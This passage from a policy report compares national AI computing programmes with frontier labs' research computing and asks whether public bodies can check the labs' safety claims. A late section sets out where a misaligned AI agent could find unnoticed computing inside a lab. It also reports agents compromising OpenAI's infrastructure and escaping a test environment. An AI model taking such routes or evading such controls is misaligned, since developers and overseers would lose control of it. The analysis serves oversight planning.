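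The conversion factor for GB300s has little effect on how a licence for 35,000 of them compares with OpenAI's research allocation, because OpenAI has many Blackwell chips too. Epoch AI's model implies that Blackwell chips made up about 63% of OpenAI's H100e at the end of 2025. In August 2025 a GB300 rented for about 3.05 times as much as an H100. Using 3.05 instead of 2.53 for every Blackwell chip raises the licence to 107,000 H100e and OpenAI's research allocation to about 980,000, which moves the ratio from 10% to 11%. With a factor of 2, the ratio falls to 9%.

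Raising the factor lowers the shares of machines with older chips, because it increases OpenAI's figure but not theirs. JUPITER's share would fall from 2.7% to 2.4%. Conversions are less reliable between different makers' chips than between Nvidia's own. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, which depends more on calculating speed than on memory. H100e is therefore a reasonable unit for research computing, but a poorer one for the Gulf sites, which may mostly run finished models.

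**The growth rate.** Growth makes more difference than either of the other two. The list below compares the EU's full 600,000 H100e at the end of 2029 with OpenAI's research computing, starting from 2.6 to 3.5 million H100e in late 2026:

- If OpenAI stops growing now, the gigafactories reach 17% to 23% of its allocation.
- If OpenAI grows by half each year, they reach 5% to 7%.
- If it doubles each year, they reach 2% to 3%.
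- If it triples each year, as its electrical power did in 2024 and 2025, they reach less than 1%.

Tripling for three more years is unlikely, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips, which cannot continue for long. In an example from Epoch AI, the two labs start with a fifth of the world's computing and grow a third faster than the total. They would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as chipmakers increase the world's supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

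A slowdown would make the gigafactories and the British expansion look larger than in the faster scenarios. It could also make chips harder for governments to get, because the labs would compete for a larger share of the supply. A state that has already contracted for its chips would be better placed than one still choosing a builder.

The ranking of owners holds under all these assumptions, since none of them affects how many chips CoreWeave or the hyperscalers have relative to governments. The programmes of countries other than the United States and China also stay at or below 7% of OpenAI's research allocation and about 15% of the smallest lab's under all these assumptions. China's position relative to the smallest lab is the least certain result, because it depends on who controls the local centres, and no official source breaks that down.

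## What the gap means for AI research outside the labs

A country with 1% of a frontier lab's research computing can still train a useful language model, and several have done so. Such a country will find it much harder to learn which new methods work at the scale of the leading models, or to check what the labs report about their own systems.

### What national programmes have trained

About 40% of the national model projects in CNAS's index train a model from scratch. Most of the others adapt a foreign open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. According to CNAS, about two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models lag far behind the frontier.

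Switzerland's Apertus is the best documented. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the opening of the Alps supercomputer prompted the project, because researchers wanted to know whether a public machine could handle work on this scale. They first had to deal with slow storage and unstable network connections, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), *Apertus*, describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each learned from 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. The computing for the larger model can be estimated from those figures:

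1. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Six times 70 billion times 15 trillion is 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations.
2. At 30% of an H100's 16-bit peak speed, that takes 5.9 million chip-hours, or 60 days on 4,096 chips, the most the team used at once.
3. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the same computing would cost about $12 million.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's research chips could supply 5.9 million chip-hours every seven hours.

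| Model | Country | Parameters | Training compute (calculations) | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (2025) | Switzerland | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Up to 4,096 GH200s |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | UAE | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Up to 4,096 A100s, rented from Amazon |
| ALLaM (2025 version) | Saudi Arabia | 34 billion | Not known | Not known |
| A.X K2 (2026) | South Korea | 688 billion | Up to 8 × 10²⁴ on state chips | About 768 B200s from the state |
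| GPT-4o (2024), for comparison | United States | Not published | 1–5 × 10²⁵ | Not published |

Falcon came from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research body in Abu Dhabi. More recent Emirati models include K2 Think, which dates from 2025, has 32 billion parameters and is built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In Saudi Arabia, a version of ALLaM powered Humain Chat at its launch. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has needed its big new campuses for models of these sizes.

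South Korea has probably come closest to the leaders. On 18 August 2026 its government cut the competition for a national model from four teams to three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It dropped Motif Technologies, although Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combination of tests. That score ranked the model 10th in the world and first outside the United States and China, Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The judges marked Motif down on usability. Some critics suspected teams of tuning their models to the tests, but Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*.

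The ministry plans to supply about 1,000 B200s in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first. Officials value the support at 40 billion won per team for six months. That works out to about $7 per chip-hour if each team gets 1,000 chips, and three times as much if each gets a third of them, so each team will almost certainly get the full 1,000. If Motif had 768 B200s, it reached 10th place with state computing equal to 0.2% of OpenAI's research allocation at the end of 2025. However, Motif may also have had other chips, and 10th place may be far behind first.

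A model well behind the leaders can be good enough for a particular job. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

### Does computing decide who builds a strong model?

The main argument for giving outside researchers more computing is that they need it to run experiments. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 went on work other than the final training runs of released models. Outsiders see little of this work and could not afford to repeat most of it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that a developer may not know how well a training method works on a frontier model until after spending millions of dollars on computing.

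The advantage may also grow by itself. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that a lab whose chips start running sooner gets stronger models, which bring in customers and provide better tools for building the next generation. In South Korea, Lim Woo-hyung, who co-heads LG AI Research, said that small models alone would not close the gap with the big technology companies, though he had an obvious interest in getting more chips (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*).

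The best evidence on the other side comes from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025 and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on an index of cyber skills in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its score matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai's budget has probably grown since mid-2025, so GLM-5.3 may have required more than $216 million.

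These budgets can be converted into chips at the $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume:

| | Research computing in one year | H100e, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | 5,400–10,700 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 8,200–16,400, plus any of its own hardware |
| JUPITER | Publicly owned | 23,500 |
| Alps | Publicly owned | 10,800 |

Germany's JUPITER therefore has more computing power than either company was renting for research, and Alps has about as much as each of them was renting. A shortage of chips alone cannot explain why no European public programme has matched the two companies.

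How they spent the money explains more. Final training runs took 12.3% of Z.ai's budget, or about $27 million for a year's models. Apertus's largest run would have cost nearly half that amount. But Z.ai had another $190 million or so for the rest of its research, whereas Alps also has to serve scientists in other fields. The Apertus team also used only openly available text and removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including text in older collections.

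Followers also save money by learning from the leaders. They read published papers, pick up rumours and study how the leading models behave. Some also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A government would find this practice harder to defend than a start-up would, and a lab could cut off access to its model.

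If followers could skip most experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's budget. These runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's budget and 9.6% of OpenAI's, but Z.ai's share, 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

Small experiments can also produce ideas that the labs adopt. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the record is now under two minutes. METR points out that a contestant invented the Muon optimiser for this contest. Muon is a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and developers now use it widely. The Apertus team tested its own changes on models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and found efficiency gains of 30% to 40%. A university can afford tests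 like these, but it may need a lab to test whether the ideas still work in models hundreds of times larger.

Computing matters most for getting ahead of the frontier labs. A team that is content to stay at least six months behind them seems to need roughly 10,000 H100-equivalent chips for a year, along with skilled staff and the freedom to copy what works. Several governments have that many chips, but they divide them among hundreds of projects.

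### When AI agents do the research

Everything so far assumes that people run the experiments. At the labs, AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, now do part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Emberson estimates how fast this use was growing in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The median had reached $2,400 a day by the November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

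*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users of AI agents spend up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's 33% margin in 2025 implies that about two-thirds of what it charged went on computing. If that holds for agents, $23,000 a day pays for about 320 H100e running around the clock at $2 an hour each. The largest grant on Britain's Isambard-AI provides 160 H100e. The 320 H100e only run the agents, and any experiments the agents start need more chips.

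The 3.1 figure measures how long the agents ran. Kahn describes it as days of research output in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), but an agent can run all day without finding anything.

METR tested whether AI agents could improve on a NanoGPT record from March 2026, counting the cost of both the agents and their experiments. The "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become better value than agents, was between zero and $3,000 for the agents tested. Human contestants need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, so the best agents were better value than people for about one such improvement. Newer models may do better, and people working with agents may achieve more than either alone.

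Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most of METR's runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents had four H100 servers available at all times. Even so, agents that can start experiments freely will use a lot of computing, and the labs can give them far more of it than anyone else can.

No lab has published what share of its research computing AI agents direct. Even a small share would exceed what a state can offer one project. South Korea's biggest government cluster has about 9,300 H100e, or 0.3% of the research computing that OpenAI probably has now. If agents directed 10% of OpenAI's research computing, they would be using 260,000 to 350,000 H100e, more than the identified holdings of China's central state.

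There is little sign that agents choose how to spend a budget of that size. OpenAI writes that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning is a minimal part of its agents' output, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed human intervention. But success rates are rising. Udinmwen reports that agents now complete 46% of multi-hour research tasks unaided, although they fail three-quarters of the hardest coding tasks.

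### Where a misaligned system would find computing

To improve itself or train a successor, a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) would need many chips and a way to use them unnoticed. An agent inside a lab's research organisation already has an account, access to the code and a reason to start training jobs, so nobody would be surprised to see it use a thousand chips.

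On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down the service it used to run training jobs. CNAS describes the incident OpenAI disclosed the next day as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI has not suggested that the agents were trying to train a successor, but the incident is evidence that agents can get past the controls on the systems where they work.

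The hyperscalers together own far more chips than any lab uses for research, but a lab's own agents can reach its research pool more easily. A hyperscaler's chips are divided among customers with separate accounts, and most of the chips are busy. An intruder would have to break into many accounts or pay for the time, and customers would notice missing capacity.

The difference is less clear at Google, because an agent at DeepMind might face fewer barriers to reaching the rest of the company's computing hardware. Separate cloud companies control nearly all the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and could switch it off.

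State programmes are poor targets by comparison because they are small and many require written applications that people review before awarding computing time. Governments' emergency powers over companies could reach many more chips, but an AI system could benefit from those powers only by deceiving or persuading the officials who hold them. The powers are more useful to a government that wants to stop a lab's cluster. Officials would first need to learn quickly that something was wrong, and in July OpenAI itself found the problem in its systems.

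Restricting one dangerous model may do little to reduce the computing available to other models. In August OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class work in one type of training fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. An inspector who wanted to slow research as a whole would have to watch total computing as well as individual models.

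### Can public bodies check the labs' safety claims?

How much computing outside researchers need depends on the claim they are checking. Testing how a finished model behaves takes little computing of their own, because the lab can run the model and give them access to it. Checking a claim about training may mean repeating the training. The table shows how long two public machines would need if they did nothing else, based on the estimates above and the earlier examples for OpenAI's models.

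| Check | Chip-hours | Isambard-AI | JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $10,000 test of research agents | 5,000 | 1 hour | 13 minutes |
| Repeating a run the size of Apertus 70B | 5.9 million | 6 weeks | 10 days |
| Repeating a run the size of GPT-4o's | 19 million | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| Repeating a run the size of GPT-4.5's | 173 million | 3.6 years | 10 months |

METR spent a little over $10,000 on its agent tests, and the results are directly relevant to how fast AI might speed up its own development. Public bodies can easily afford work like this. They can also study open-weight models. Apertus is especially useful because its developers published the code, the data preparation scripts and copies of the model from different stages of training, which researchers can use to trace when an unwanted behaviour appeared.

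Claims about the newest models are harder to check. A safety method that works on a model the size of Apertus may fail on a much larger one, and testing it at full scale could occupy a national machine for months. Even the largest run in the table dates from early 2025. It is unclear whether Britain's AI Security Institute has enough time on the public machines for even a run the size of GPT-4o's.

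Checking many other claims depends more on access than on computing. OpenAI's success rates for its agents come from an automated classifier that it runs on its own records. An outsider could not repeat that measurement without the records, even with far more computing. Testing an unreleased model also requires the lab's cooperation, and keeping the model's weights on a university machine with hundreds of users is risky.

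OpenAI says it and other companies should have to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has gone further and called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown, according to Kahn. A law that gave inspectors access to a lab's records and models would probably do more for oversight than another 10,000 public chips. Inspectors would still need enough computing to analyse samples of what the labs' agents do, and they will need more as the labs use more agents.

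Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that democracies do joint research on the safety and security of frontier AI. Germany, Switzerland, Japan and Britain could do part of this work by dividing hundreds of small experiments among their largest public machines. They could not easily repeat one very large training run this way, because the machines are in four different countries.
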